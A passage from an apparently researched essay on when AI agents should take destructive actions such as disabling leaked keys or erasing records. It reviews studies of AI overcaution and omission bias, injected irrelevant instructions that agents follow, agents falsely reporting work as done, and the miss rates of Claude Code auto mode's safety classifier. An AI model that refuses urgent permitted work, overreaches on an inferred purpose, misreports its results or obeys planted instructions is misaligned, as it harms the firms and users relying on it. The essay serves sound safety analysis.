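GPT-4o improved most when the examples included people's reasons, although there were only 50 of these per scenario, compared with 303 bare answers. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that explanations were critical. The Gemini results don't support this, since Gemini did slightly better with bare answers. Gemini also matched people's answers more closely in unfamiliar scenarios than in the ones it had trained on, so differences of five or six points probably mean little. The large drop from the first column is more convincing, even though the columns cover slightly different sets of scenarios.

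A model could also close part of the gap by granting every exception, which would be dangerous in an agent that can delete things. The researchers checked for this and concluded that the models had not simply learned to refuse less. But they didn't test whether the training carries over to erasing data or disabling accounts, where a wrong exception does far more harm than losing a cent.

### A preference for doing nothing

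People tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. Psychologists call this omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that this bias was stronger in language models than in people.

Researchers gave 22 problems to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Nine set self-interest against the common good, and 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually recommended inaction. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, adds that they did so whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

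The effect was large in questions about helping others, such as whether to stay in a job you hate but that benefits many people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

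The models were also biased towards answering "no". Using everyday dilemmas from Reddit, the researchers asked about taking an action and then about not taking it. The bias averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models. An agent with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should I disable this key?" and "Should I leave this key active?"

Cheung and colleagues trace both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had the biases, but the version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on psychology experiments. This explanation is plausible because people who rate a chatbot's answers may prefer answers that don't recommend drastic steps. But the comparison covers only one family of models, so the cause may differ in others.

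### Results for newer models

The closest thing to a replication is *OMIT the Action*, which tested 13 models on 218 moral dilemmas but had no human comparison group. Each dilemma comes in two versions with the same possible outcomes and opposite defaults. In an invented example, a leaked key stays active in the first version unless the agent disables it, and in the second a colleague will disable the key unless the agent stops him. An agent that does nothing in both versions leaves the key active in the first and lets the colleague disable it in the second, so it can't be choosing based on the outcome.

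| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

All 13 models had some omission bias, but most of them favored the same outcome in both versions most of the time. In the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model had less of the bias. Rarely choosing inaction doesn't guarantee good judgement, though. Gemini 2.0 Flash acted in both versions of more than a fifth of the dilemmas, which is as inconsistent as doing nothing in both.

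The percentages probably overstate the problem, because the researchers chose dilemmas on which moral theories disagree. In a random sample from the full pool, average inaction in the eight main models fell from 30% to 17%. The test also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for saying no, since "no" means inaction in both versions. A model that answered no to everything would appear to have the strongest possible omission bias.

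The researchers also tried four prompts on the eight main models. Step-by-step reasoning cut the average rate of inaction from 30.0% to 14.0%, and stating a moral principle before answering cut it to 20.7%. The other two prompts asked for a tentative answer first, and both raised the rate. It rose to 40.4% when the model then had to give the best case against its answer, and to 56.7% when it had to imagine the opposite default. The researchers suspect that a model that starts with a cautious answer then finds reasons to keep it. The two helpful prompts also made models act in both versions more often, so part of the improvement only replaced one inconsistency with another.

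Other dilemma studies suggest that inaction is not a fixed trait of AI models. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* used the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Across 1,000 requests each, GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time, while o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so 99.2% of the time. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers to such dilemmas can change when the options are labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Advice that can change with a label is a poor guide to what a model would do with a real account.

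### Benchmarks that require deletion

Terminal-Bench gives an AI agent a task in an isolated computer environment, then uses a program to check the final state. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on the 89 tasks of version 2.1. GPT-5.5 completed 73% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 70%, and Qwen 3.6 35B completed the fewest, at 31%.

At least one Terminal-Bench task has deletion as the right answer. In git-leak-recovery, somebody has committed a secret to a repository and then moved the branch back to hide it. The agent must save the secret to a separate file, remove every trace of it from the repository and leave everything else unchanged. Kilo's *We Asked Grok Build 0.1 to Recover a Secret Hidden in Git* describes a successful run. (Kilo makes a coding tool and uses its own version of the benchmark.)

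The model found the secret in a commit that no branch led to. It saved the secret and cleared the reflog, Git's local record of where branches used to point. It then checked the repository, found the secret still there, told Git to delete it permanently, and checked again. This took about 41 seconds. If the model had reported success after clearing the reflog, anyone who knew where to look could still have found the secret.

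The checker also compares the project's files with a known-good copy, so an agent fails if it changes the wrong file. The checker does not grade what the agent tells the user, so an agent that leaves the secret in place gets the same score whether it admits this or claims to have removed it.

The task explicitly asks for the deletion, so it tests skill more than judgement. The agent can pass without revoking anything, although Kilo recommends doing so after a real leak. The correct solution also leaves the secret in a new file. One successful run doesn't establish a success rate, and GPT-5.5's overall 73% doesn't show how often it passes this task.

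The gap may reflect how the field thinks about good behavior. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through typed commands, finds that evaluations mostly emphasize final outcomes and cover recovery and control of side effects unevenly. The survey's own list of seven skills includes respecting restrictions on deletion but has no separate entry for stopping harm that began before the agent started work.

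### Doing too much and too little

Mavali and colleagues also measured whether agents do things that the task doesn't need. They removed a necessary detail from each Terminal-Bench instruction and put it somewhere the agent would naturally look, such as a code comment. They placed an irrelevant instruction next to it, for example to create a marker file. A good agent should use the detail and ignore the irrelevant instruction.

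GPT-5.5 completed 85% of the tasks it could normally solve once it had seen the missing detail, but it also carried out 73% of the irrelevant instructions it saw. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 77% of such tasks and carried out 6% of the irrelevant instructions. Each model's score is the share of tasks it completed multiplied by the share of irrelevant instructions it ignored, which is 23% for GPT-5.5 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.7.

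The result means that a very capable agent can still overstep. It doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 is likely to delete the wrong files, because the irrelevant instructions were harmless. The researchers also tried six defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The defenses that stopped agents from following irrelevant instructions often stopped them from using the necessary detail too, so making agents more suspicious was a poor remedy.

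The tests measure different parts of the three failures:

| Test | Refusing | Mild step reported as done | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues | Yes, in written answers | No | No |
| Cheung and colleagues; *OMIT the Action* | Yes, in written answers | No | No |
| git-leak-recovery | Only as a failed task | Catches the leftover secret but not the false claim | Yes, for files in the repository |
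| Mavali and colleagues | Only as a failed task | No | Partly, by counting unnecessary actions |

None of these tests measures whether an agent does too little in an emergency. Feng and colleagues come closest by counting the safety steps that agents skipped, but nobody was causing damage while those agents worked.

### A test for emergencies

A test could simulate the small firm with an imitation cloud provider, so that nobody suffers a real loss. The researchers would put a working key in a public repository and tell the agent to "take care of it". One script would play the intruder and try the key at a random time, after an hour on average. Another would play the developer and take three hours to answer questions. The account would also contain a second key with a similar name, which the payment system needs.

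Each emergency needs a matching case in which decisive action would be a mistake. Otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by disabling every key it sees. In the matching case here, the exposed string could be a map key that the firm publishes on purpose.

After each run, the researchers would check three things:

1. Did the provider start refusing the leaked key before the intruder tried it?
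2. Do all the other keys still work?
3. Does the agent's final message match the state of the account?

Deactivating the key should count as full success, because a test that required deletion would reward needless destruction. In some runs, the agent should also lack permission to disable keys, to check whether it promptly hands the job to someone who can.

The researchers could then multiply the success rate in emergencies by the success rate in the matching cases. An agent that always disables keys would score zero, as would one that never does, and an agent that succeeds in 80% of each would score 64%. The researchers should score the accuracy of the final messages separately, since a developer can still act on an honest report of failure.

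With 100 pairs, a measured success rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about six points. That is enough to tell a good agent from a mediocre one, but not to find rare disasters. A mistake that happens once in 1,000 runs would have about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100 emergencies.

The researchers should also vary how soon the harm could happen. In some runs, the key could be in a private repository that only two colleagues can read, where waiting three hours for an answer is reasonable. If an agent asks and waits in both situations, it is probably following a fixed habit without considering how soon somebody might use the key.

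## Restating the default: the least destructive action that meets the purpose

An agent follows the least-destructive default when it asks about a leaked key and waits, even though a stranger could use the key within minutes. Developers can add an exception for leaked keys, or they can conclude that the default itself needs rewording, because overwriting the key in a file doesn't stop the leak.

Under the reworded rule, the agent takes the least destructive action that achieves the request's purpose. If S is the set of actions that achieve the purpose and D(a) is how much action a deletes, stops or disables, the agent picks the action in S with the lowest D(a). Under the original default, the agent picks the lowest D among all plausible readings of the request, including readings that achieve nothing.

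Whether a case counts as an exception depends partly on wording. A café that bans "dogs, except guide dogs" and a café that bans "pet dogs" both let guide dogs in. They differ only in cases the owner didn't foresee, such as a police dog, which the first café bans and the second allows. Similarly, an agent with a mild default and a list of exceptions will respond mildly to an emergency that isn't on the list, while an agent with the restated rule has to work out what the request is for.

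### The sufficiency test in four cases

The sufficiency test is whether a milder action would achieve the request's purpose. The table applies it to one case of each kind.

| Request | Purpose | Actions that fail | Least destructive action left |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take care of" the leaked key | Strangers can't use the account | Overwriting the text, making the repository private, rewriting its history | Deactivating the key at the provider |
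| Ms. Keller's "delete everything you have on me" | The firm keeps only what it lawfully may | Closing her account, archiving her file, replacing her name with a code | Erasing 11 records and keeping three invoices |
| "Deal with" the program spending $600 an hour | The spending stops until somebody fixes the program | Sending an alert, throttling, killing a program that restarts itself | Pausing the program, or deactivating its key if a pause won't hold |
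| "Somebody's in my email," when the stranger has a stolen session | The stranger can't read the mailbox | Changing the password while old sessions stay open, or ending the sessions while the stranger knows the password | Doing both, and removing apps that the manager doesn't recognize |

The agent has to test combinations of steps. In the mailbox case, neither changing the password nor ending the sessions is enough alone, so an agent that tested each step separately would reject both.

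The test also covers timing. Asking the manager about Keller's data is fine because the firm has a month, but asking about the runaway program at 9 p.m. fails the test if nobody will answer until morning.

Sometimes no action meets the purpose, so the restated rule can't be applied. If strangers have already copied the firm's customer list, for example, the agent can't get the copies back. It then has to settle for a smaller purpose, such as preventing further copies, and tell the manager what it couldn't achieve.

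### What courts mean by "equally effective"

Courts apply a similar test, called proportionality, when a government restricts a right. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) sets out four questions that Lord Reed, a UK judge, adapted from a 1986 Canadian case. He used them in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), a UK Supreme Court case about the Treasury's decision to restrict an Iranian bank's access to Britain's financial markets.

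1. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to the objective?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure "without unacceptably compromising" the objective?
4. Is the benefit worth the harm to the people affected?

The third question, necessity, is the law's version of the sufficiency test. A milder measure counts as an alternative only if it works, but courts disagree about whether one that works slightly less well counts.

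The German Federal Constitutional Court (2021) reads the test strictly. It reviewed an April 2021 law that limited whom people could meet during the COVID-19 pandemic. An alternative defeats such a law only if it is "clearly established" that it would be equally effective "in every respect", without putting greater burdens on other people. Masks and distancing didn't meet this standard because they reduced the risk of infection less than avoiding the meeting did. Because the facts were uncertain, the court asked only whether parliament's assessment was tenable.

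The EU's Court of Justice uses slightly softer words. In a 2024 case about fingerprints on identity cards, it asked whether milder means could "reasonably" achieve the aim in an equally effective way, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-61/22 / Judgment* (2024). The court's adviser, the Advocate General, had written of a "similarly effective manner", as IEU Monitoring reports. A photograph alone still failed. The court's press release, which Avukati reproduces, explains that a photograph is less effective because age, illness or surgery can change a face. (The court struck down the regulation anyway, because the EU had adopted it on the wrong legal basis.)

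Canada's test is looser as written. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), members of a religious community objected to Alberta's rule requiring a photo on every driver's license. They proposed licenses without photos, stamped as not valid for identification. The majority wrote that an alternative need not achieve the government's goal to exactly the same degree, as long as it gives "sufficient protection, in all the circumstances".

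But it rejected the stamped license because a criminal could take over the identity of a driver whose photo wasn't in the database. The community argued that the added risk was low because few people would want an exemption. The majority replied that the community was still accepting some increase in risk, so its argument didn't help at the necessity stage. If any increase in risk rules out an alternative, the looser test is hardly looser than Germany's.

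The result also depended on how the judges described the purpose. A dissenting judge thought that a few hundred religious objectors added very little to the risk of identity theft in the province, because more than 700,000 Albertans had no driver's license. The majority said that the purpose was to protect the licensing system itself, where every missing photo leaves a gap. The stamped license was good enough for limiting identity theft in the province as a whole, but not for protecting the licensing system. The majority itself warned against describing a purpose so exactly that no alternative could meet it.

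A court that rejects a slightly less effective alternative at the third question, necessity, can still consider the difference at the fourth, balancing. Weinrib (2010) describes Israel's Supreme Court as giving balancing a critical role, whereas Canada's has traditionally concentrated on necessity.

### Whether a holding step is effective enough

Under the German reading, an agent would have to delete the leaked key. Deactivating it is slightly less effective because a colleague might switch it back on, so it isn't equal "in every respect". Irreversible actions are often a little more certain to work than reversible ones, so this reading would largely defeat the purpose of a mild default.

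The strict reading makes more sense for a court than for an agent. Judges have good reason not to overrule an elected parliament when the facts are uncertain, but an agent doesn't have a parliament's kind of authority over the firm. If every doubt about the milder step counted in favor of the harsher one, agents would do more damage when they knew less.

An agent should therefore use something like the Canadian wording. A milder action is enough if the person who made the request would accept the remaining harm. Throttling the runaway program cuts the spending by 90%, but the manager is unlikely to accept losing $60 an hour all night. She probably would accept a small chance that somebody reactivates a key before the developer deletes it. For Keller's data, the law sets the standard, so the agent can't decide that masking most of her details is close enough.

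A holding step also has the narrower purpose of preventing harm until a person decides. Deactivating the key fully achieves this for as long as the key stays inactive. The agent should judge deactivation against the full purpose once the developer has answered or the deadline for an answer has passed.

Under its legal test, the German court doesn't count an alternative as milder if it shifts the burden to other people. Leaving the faulty invoice program running to protect the firm's evening sales would shift the burden to customers, who would get the wrong invoices.

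The restated rule also needs something like the fourth question. Suppose a forgotten program costs $3 a day, and the agent can stop it only by disabling billing for the whole cloud project, which may destroy the firm's data. This is the only action in S, so the rule selects it, but the agent should leave the program running and ask. The Canadian majority cites the legal scholar Peter Hogg, who considers the fourth question redundant because it essentially repeats the first, about the importance of the objective. But the restated rule has no first question, and many requests to an agent are trivial, so an agent needs the fourth.

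### Four ways to design the default

The restated rule has three main alternatives. The table shows how each design would handle two cases. In the first, a key leaks while the developer is asleep. In the second, a manager tells the agent to "sort out that file", referring to a payroll file that another company sent by mistake and the firm promised to destroy.

| Design | Leaked key | Payroll file | Typical failure |
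|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute default, with hard cases sent to a person | Leaves the key active and sends a message | Keeps the file and asks | Harm continues until somebody answers |
| Closed list of exceptions | Deactivates the key if the list includes leaked keys | Keeps the file unless the list covers it | Nobody foresaw the case |
| Restated rule | Deactivates the key | Deletes the file and its copies, if it knows of the promise | The agent misreads the purpose |
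| Case-by-case cost judgement | Deactivates or deletes the key, depending on its estimates | Deletes or keeps the file, depending on its estimates | The estimates are wrong |

The best argument for an absolute default is that it leaves the agent little to decide. In *Formalism*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1988) argues that rules work by restricting the choices of the person who applies them, and that this is sometimes desirable. It is especially desirable when the decision-maker is unreliable, and agents have followed irrelevant instructions that they found in files.

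A developer can coherently write a default with no exceptions if Schauer (2011) is right that legal rules need not be open to exceptions nobody foresaw. He argues this in *On the Open Texture of Law* against H.L.A. Hart, and some legal philosophers who follow Hart would object that no rule can be absolute. A default with no exceptions would suit a company where somebody answers the agent within minutes at any hour, but not a small firm where everyone goes home at night.

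A closed list lets people do the difficult thinking in advance, at a calmer time. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content a judge settles afterwards. "Drive at no more than 50" is a rule, and "drive safely" is a standard. The distinction doesn't depend on how detailed a law is, so a closed list can be long or short. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) compares rules and standards by the costs of writing and applying them.

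A list of exceptions saves staff time when it covers common emergencies. Suppose specialists need 40 hours to write and test an exception for leaked keys, and staff need half an hour to judge each leak without it. The exception makes up for the time spent on it after 80 leaks. A large software company might have that many within a year, but no small firm will receive 80 payroll files by mistake, so nobody will write an exception for misdirected payroll files.

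The restated rule covers the payroll file because it requires the action to meet the purpose. This idea goes back to a 1958 debate between Hart and Lon Fuller about an invented rule, "no vehicles in the park". *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes Hart's view that such a rule has clear applications surrounded by uncertain ones. Fuller thought that a rule's wording alone could never settle a case. An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, but few people would want the rule to keep it away from someone who has collapsed. "Get that key out of the repo" is also clear, but an agent that does only what the words describe leaves the account open.

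Case-by-case judgement goes further and lets the agent weigh everything. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, calls this approach particularistic and treats it as compatible with the idea of law as rule-following. The best argument for case-by-case judgement is that an agent with perfect estimates would never do worse than one following a fixed rule. But an agent's estimates can be badly wrong, as the earlier cost comparison showed, and the manager can't easily predict what the agent will do.

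The restated rule and case-by-case judgement both require the agent to look at each situation, but they differ in which reasons count. Suppose the firm's drive is full, and the agent can either delete old files or move them to storage that costs $5 a month. Either action would free the space, so under the restated rule the agent must move the files. An agent using case-by-case judgement might estimate that the files are worth less than $5 a month and delete them.

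A firm can also combine the designs, with a short list for leaked keys and other common emergencies and the restated rule for everything else. The firm would then depend on the agent's reading of purpose only in unusual cases, though the agent is also most likely to misread the purpose in those cases.

### A small example in default logic

Lawyers call a rule defeasible if particular circumstances can defeat it. A review of *Allowing for Exceptions* gives the example of killing, which is a crime unless the killer acted in self-defense. Default logic is a formal way to reason with such rules. Its defaults have the form A : B / C, which means "if A is true, and nothing known contradicts B, conclude C".

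Suppose M means that the request is unclear, L means that the key is public and still works, and K means that the key should stay active. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The agent has two defaults:

- d₁ = M : K / K. If the request is unclear, keep the key active.
- d₂ = M ∧ L : ¬K / ¬K. If the request is unclear and the key has leaked, disable it.

If the agent knows only M, d₁ applies and the key stays active. Once it learns L, both defaults could apply. If it uses d₁ first, K contradicts d₂ and blocks it, and if it uses d₂ first, ¬K blocks d₁. The logic therefore allows two sets of conclusions and provides no rule for choosing between them. A common solution is to prefer the more specific default. Since d₂ requires L as well as everything d₁ requires, it takes priority, and the agent disables the key.

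The agent then finds that this is the map key that the firm publishes on purpose (P). A third default, d₃ = M ∧ L ∧ P : K / K, is more specific still, so the key stays active after all. The conclusion has now changed twice, whereas in ordinary logic a new fact never removes an earlier conclusion.

The example also shows that the method depends on the agent checking how the firm uses the map key. Default logic doesn't treat missing information as an obstacle, so an agent that hasn't discovered P will disable the key. This breaks the map on the contact page, even though the agent reasoned correctly.

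Specificity doesn't settle every conflict either. Suppose one default is to erase a customer's data on request, and another is to keep data under a legal hold. Neither condition is a special case of the other, so someone who knows the law has to decide that the hold takes priority for the records it covers.

No developer can write a default for every fact that might matter. Hart thought a legal rule could bind people even though nobody could list all its exceptions. Holton, in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, offers a logical framework meant to show how this is possible, but *Exceptions and Supersession* finds his solution unsatisfactory. An agent told to take the least destructive action that meets the purpose of a request doesn't need a complete list of exceptions, but it does need to know that purpose.

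### When the agent gets the purpose wrong

A mistake about the purpose can lead the agent to destroy data unnecessarily. Suppose the manager types "get rid of the old customer files" because the folder is cluttered. The agent knows that data protection law limits how long firms may keep personal data, and infers that she wants to comply. Hiding or archiving the files would not meet that purpose, so the agent permanently deletes them and their backups. Under the original default, it would have hidden the files, and she could have restored them with a click.

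An agent can also get the purpose roughly right but state it too strictly. If it decides that nobody must ever be able to misuse the firm's cloud account again, it will have to close the account, because deactivating one key can't guarantee that. The Canadian majority's warning about overly exact purposes applies here too.

One reply is that the agent may use a request's purpose to rule out insufficient actions, but never to widen the target. In the "cancel my job" incident, the agent might infer that the user wants to save money, but this wouldn't allow it to cancel a colleague's job. It also couldn't treat a request about one leaked key as a reason to delete every old credential in the firm. The limit is worth having because it reduces the damage a wrong guess can do.

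But the limit doesn't help with the cluttered folder, where the agent acts only on the files the manager named and destroys all of them.

The limit can also define the target too narrowly. The manager asked for a new password, and the stranger's open session isn't part of the password. A developer who types "get that key out of the repo" has named some text in a file, and the provider's list of valid keys is arguably a different target. Taken literally, the limit would prevent the agent from stopping the leak. If the agent instead decides that the real target is the stranger's access, it has used the purpose to choose the target, which the limit was supposed to prevent.

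The harder an action is to undo, the better the evidence of its purpose should be. An agent can deactivate a key based on an inferred purpose if it has permission to do so. For a purge, it should get the purpose from the person who made the request or from a written rule, such as the firm's retention schedule.

With the cluttered folder, the agent can look for an action that suits both possible purposes for now. It could move the files to storage that only the manager can open, then ask whether she wants them erased. The folder is tidy immediately, and she can still choose either outcome. Setting the files to be deleted automatically after 30 days would keep them from staying there forever if she forgets to answer, but unless a retention rule supports that date, she could permanently lose files she wanted because the agent guessed wrong.

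## Writing exceptions into an agent's permission rules

An agent can correctly conclude that it should disable a leaked key and still be unable to do it. Separate software often controls which commands the agent may run, and it will block this one if its rules have no exception for leaked keys.

Claude Code's auto mode is a useful case because Anthropic has published both its rules and its error rates. In this mode, the permission classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode is the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code, so many developers now work under these rules without choosing them.

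### How auto mode reaches a decision

Claude Code goes through three steps in order, and the first one that applies settles the matter:

1. It looks for a permission rule that the user or the firm has written. With some exceptions, a deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule makes Claude Code ask the user, and an allow rule lets the action run.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, apart from a few protected ones.
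3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

The classifier then applies four kinds of rule, which Anthropic ranks. A hard block rule applies whatever the user says. A soft block rule blocks destructive actions, such as a forced push, unless an allow exception applies or the user's message asks for that exact action.

A user can authorize a forced push by saying "force-push this branch", but not by saying "clean up the repo". According to Anthropic's documentation, even "you can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval covers only one action unless the user says it covers later ones too.

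Several default block rules cover the decisive steps that earlier examples called for.

| Blocked by default | Step that the rule may stop |
|---|---|
| Forced pushes | Purging the firm's customer list from a repository's history |
| Writing to a secret manager, a store for passwords and keys | Saving the replacement for a leaked key |
| Changing website certificates | Installing a new certificate before the authority revokes the old one |
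| Irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session | Erasing Ms. Keller's records from the shared drive |
| Changes to a shared cluster that go beyond what the user named | Stopping a runaway job that the user described but didn't identify |

These defaults are sensible because each of these actions would do serious damage in the wrong place. The user can authorize an action by naming it and its target, but someone has to be present to do that.

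A firm can also change the rules, using ordinary sentences to describe which repositories and services it trusts, add block rules and write exceptions. It is easy to leave out the marker that each list needs to keep the built-in rules. A firm that adds a single soft block rule without the marker loses the built-in protection against forced pushes.

### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. A quick check answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier looks again and reasons step by step. Anthropic published these error rates with its original description of the design:

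| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data allowed, out of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks per 10,000 actions, but it more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. That share was measured on only 52 cases, so the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request), which doesn't mention a forced push.

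Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test. Partway through a coding session, the researchers showed each of 1,053 paid testers a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Still, the gap is large, and the result is consistent with Anthropic's finding that users now approve 97% of ordinary prompts.

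None of these tests measures how often auto mode blocks an action that is urgently needed. Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary actions deactivates a leaked key. A sample of 10,000 would then contain about one such action, and blocking every one of them would raise the measured rate of needless blocks by only 0.01 percentage points. Anthropic says that a needless block only makes the agent retry once. That is true of most programming, but a leaked key keeps working during the retry, and there may be no milder way to disable it.

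### "Purge the leaked key from the repository"

Suppose the firm's developer gives the agent this instruction and leaves for the night. Anthropic hasn't published a test of such a request, so what follows is an inference from the documented rules.

The agent could probably replace the key in the file and upload the change, because auto mode allows edits in the project folder and ordinary pushes to the repository. The rules therefore allow the one step that does not disable the key.

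Rewriting the history ends with a forced push, which matches a block rule. "Purge" suggests that the developer wants the key gone from every version, but she hasn't mentioned a forced push or named a branch, so the classifier should block the push. Blocking it is reasonable given how much a forced push can disrupt the team, and doesn't make the leak worse.

The important step is deactivating the key at the cloud provider, and it is hard to predict whether the classifier will allow it. The published list of blocked actions doesn't mention this step, but the classifier might count it as a change to shared infrastructure. The developer's message refers only to the repository, so the classifier may also treat the step as unauthorized.

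The agent may have strong evidence that the key is public and still works, such as an alert from a secret scanner. But the alert is tool output (text that a program returns). Anthropic removes tool output before the classifier reads the session, so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the classifier. The classifier would therefore receive a command that disables a credential but not the alert that justifies it.

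After repeated blocks, Claude Code asks the user, but a developer who is asleep won't answer until morning. Anthropic's original design ended an unattended run at that point. According to its current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This is an improvement because the agent can at least try to alert somebody, though the key still works in either case.

The developer could have avoided the problem by writing "deactivate access key 7 at the provider", which names the action and the target. The firm can also supply the missing evidence through a hook, a small program of its own that Claude Code can run after each action. The hook can attach a note for the classifier, such as that the provider lists key 7 as active and that the scanner found it in a public repository. The hook should get these facts directly from the provider and the scanner, because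 an attacker could write the note if the hook copied text from a file in the repository.

Anthropic has started to supply some facts of this kind itself. Before running a command that might discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and gives the classifier the result.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, went further by showing the approver a command's effects before it decides. Their system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, summarizes the effects for a second model, and undoes them if that model rejects the command. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites a protected file, each paired with a safe version that uses the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems, including auto mode running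 on a different classifier model. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe versions.

This approach would suit a local rewrite of the repository's history, because the approver could check exactly what the rewrite removes. It can't test deactivating a key, because the key's status is stored at the provider and Caper cuts off the network while the command runs. Caper does this because it can't undo effects outside its own copy.

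### When a rule and its exception conflict

Suppose the firm has a rule that the agent must never disable credentials, and an exception for keys that are public and still work. When a key leaks, both apply. The outcome depends on a third rule for settling conflicts, which differs between parts of Claude Code.

| How conflicts are settled | Where Claude Code does this | Result for the leaked key |
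|---|---|---|
| The prohibition always wins | Deny rules and hard block rules | The key stays active |
| The exception wins | Allow exceptions to soft block rules | The agent deactivates the key |
| The first match wins | The order of the three steps | A deny rule blocks the command before the classifier can consider the exception |
| A person decides | Ask rules | The key stays active until somebody answers |

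If a prohibition always overrides exceptions, adding a separate exception has no effect. The firm has to narrow the prohibition itself, for example to "never disable a credential unless it is public". Giving the prohibition priority is safest for cases like a legal hold, where an exception added by mistake could let the agent destroy evidence. It works poorly in emergencies that nobody foresaw when writing the prohibition.

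Who can write an exception matters because, in auto mode, a developer's own allow exception can override a soft block rule set by the whole organization. Anthropic says this combination is not a firm boundary and recommends centrally managed deny rules for actions that must never run. The small firm could therefore use a soft block rule for disabling credentials and a deny rule for deleting records that are under a hold.

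Unlike the earlier example in default logic, Claude Code doesn't give the more specific rule priority. A broad deny rule overrides an exception, no matter how precisely the exception describes the emergency.

Narrowing a deny rule is also difficult, because these rules match the text of a command. A rule can match a command that disables a key, but it can't check whether the key is public. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions for Claude Code, and used a model to estimate how many the built-in controls could enforce. The estimate was 16.6% overall and 6.9% for rules about authorization and approval. These figures are probably too high, because the model often counted a partial match as a full one. Many rules depended on a file's contents or a system's state, which a command pattern can't check.

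An exception written in CLAUDE.md doesn't override a deny rule. The agent and the classifier both read that file, so the exception may influence what the agent attempts and what the classifier allows. But according to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in the file don't change what the permission rules permit.

A small script can check conditions that a pattern can't. The firm denies the general command for changing access keys and allows one script, which confirms that a key is exposed before deactivating it. The deny rule checks only the commands the agent writes, so it doesn't block the ones inside the script. The firm should store the script outside the project folder, because the agent can rewrite files in that folder without review. It should also give the script its own login to the cloud account, with permission to deactivate keys but not to delete them. If the script deactivates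 a key by mistake, the developer can then switch it back on.

### The parts of an exception rule

"In an emergency, the agent may disable credentials" is a bad exception because it doesn't define an emergency and would cover every key the firm owns. A sound rule has eight parts, each of which prevents a particular mistake.

| Part | What the rule specifies | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that brings the rule into play | The agent disables any key that looks risky |
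| Evidence | The facts to confirm, and where | The agent disables the map key on the contact page |
| Permitted action | What the agent may do, and what it may not | The agent deletes the key when deactivation was enough |
| Exact target | How to identify the one thing affected | The agent erases the wrong Keller's data |
| Holding step | The reversible measure that comes first | Nobody can correct a wrong decision |
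| Time limit | When the permission ends, and what happens if nobody answers | A temporary archive becomes permanent |
| Verification | How to confirm the result | The agent reports a key as disabled while it still works |
| Report | Whom to tell, and what | A colleague finds a service down and reactivates the leaked key |

The small firm could write its rule for an exposed key like this:

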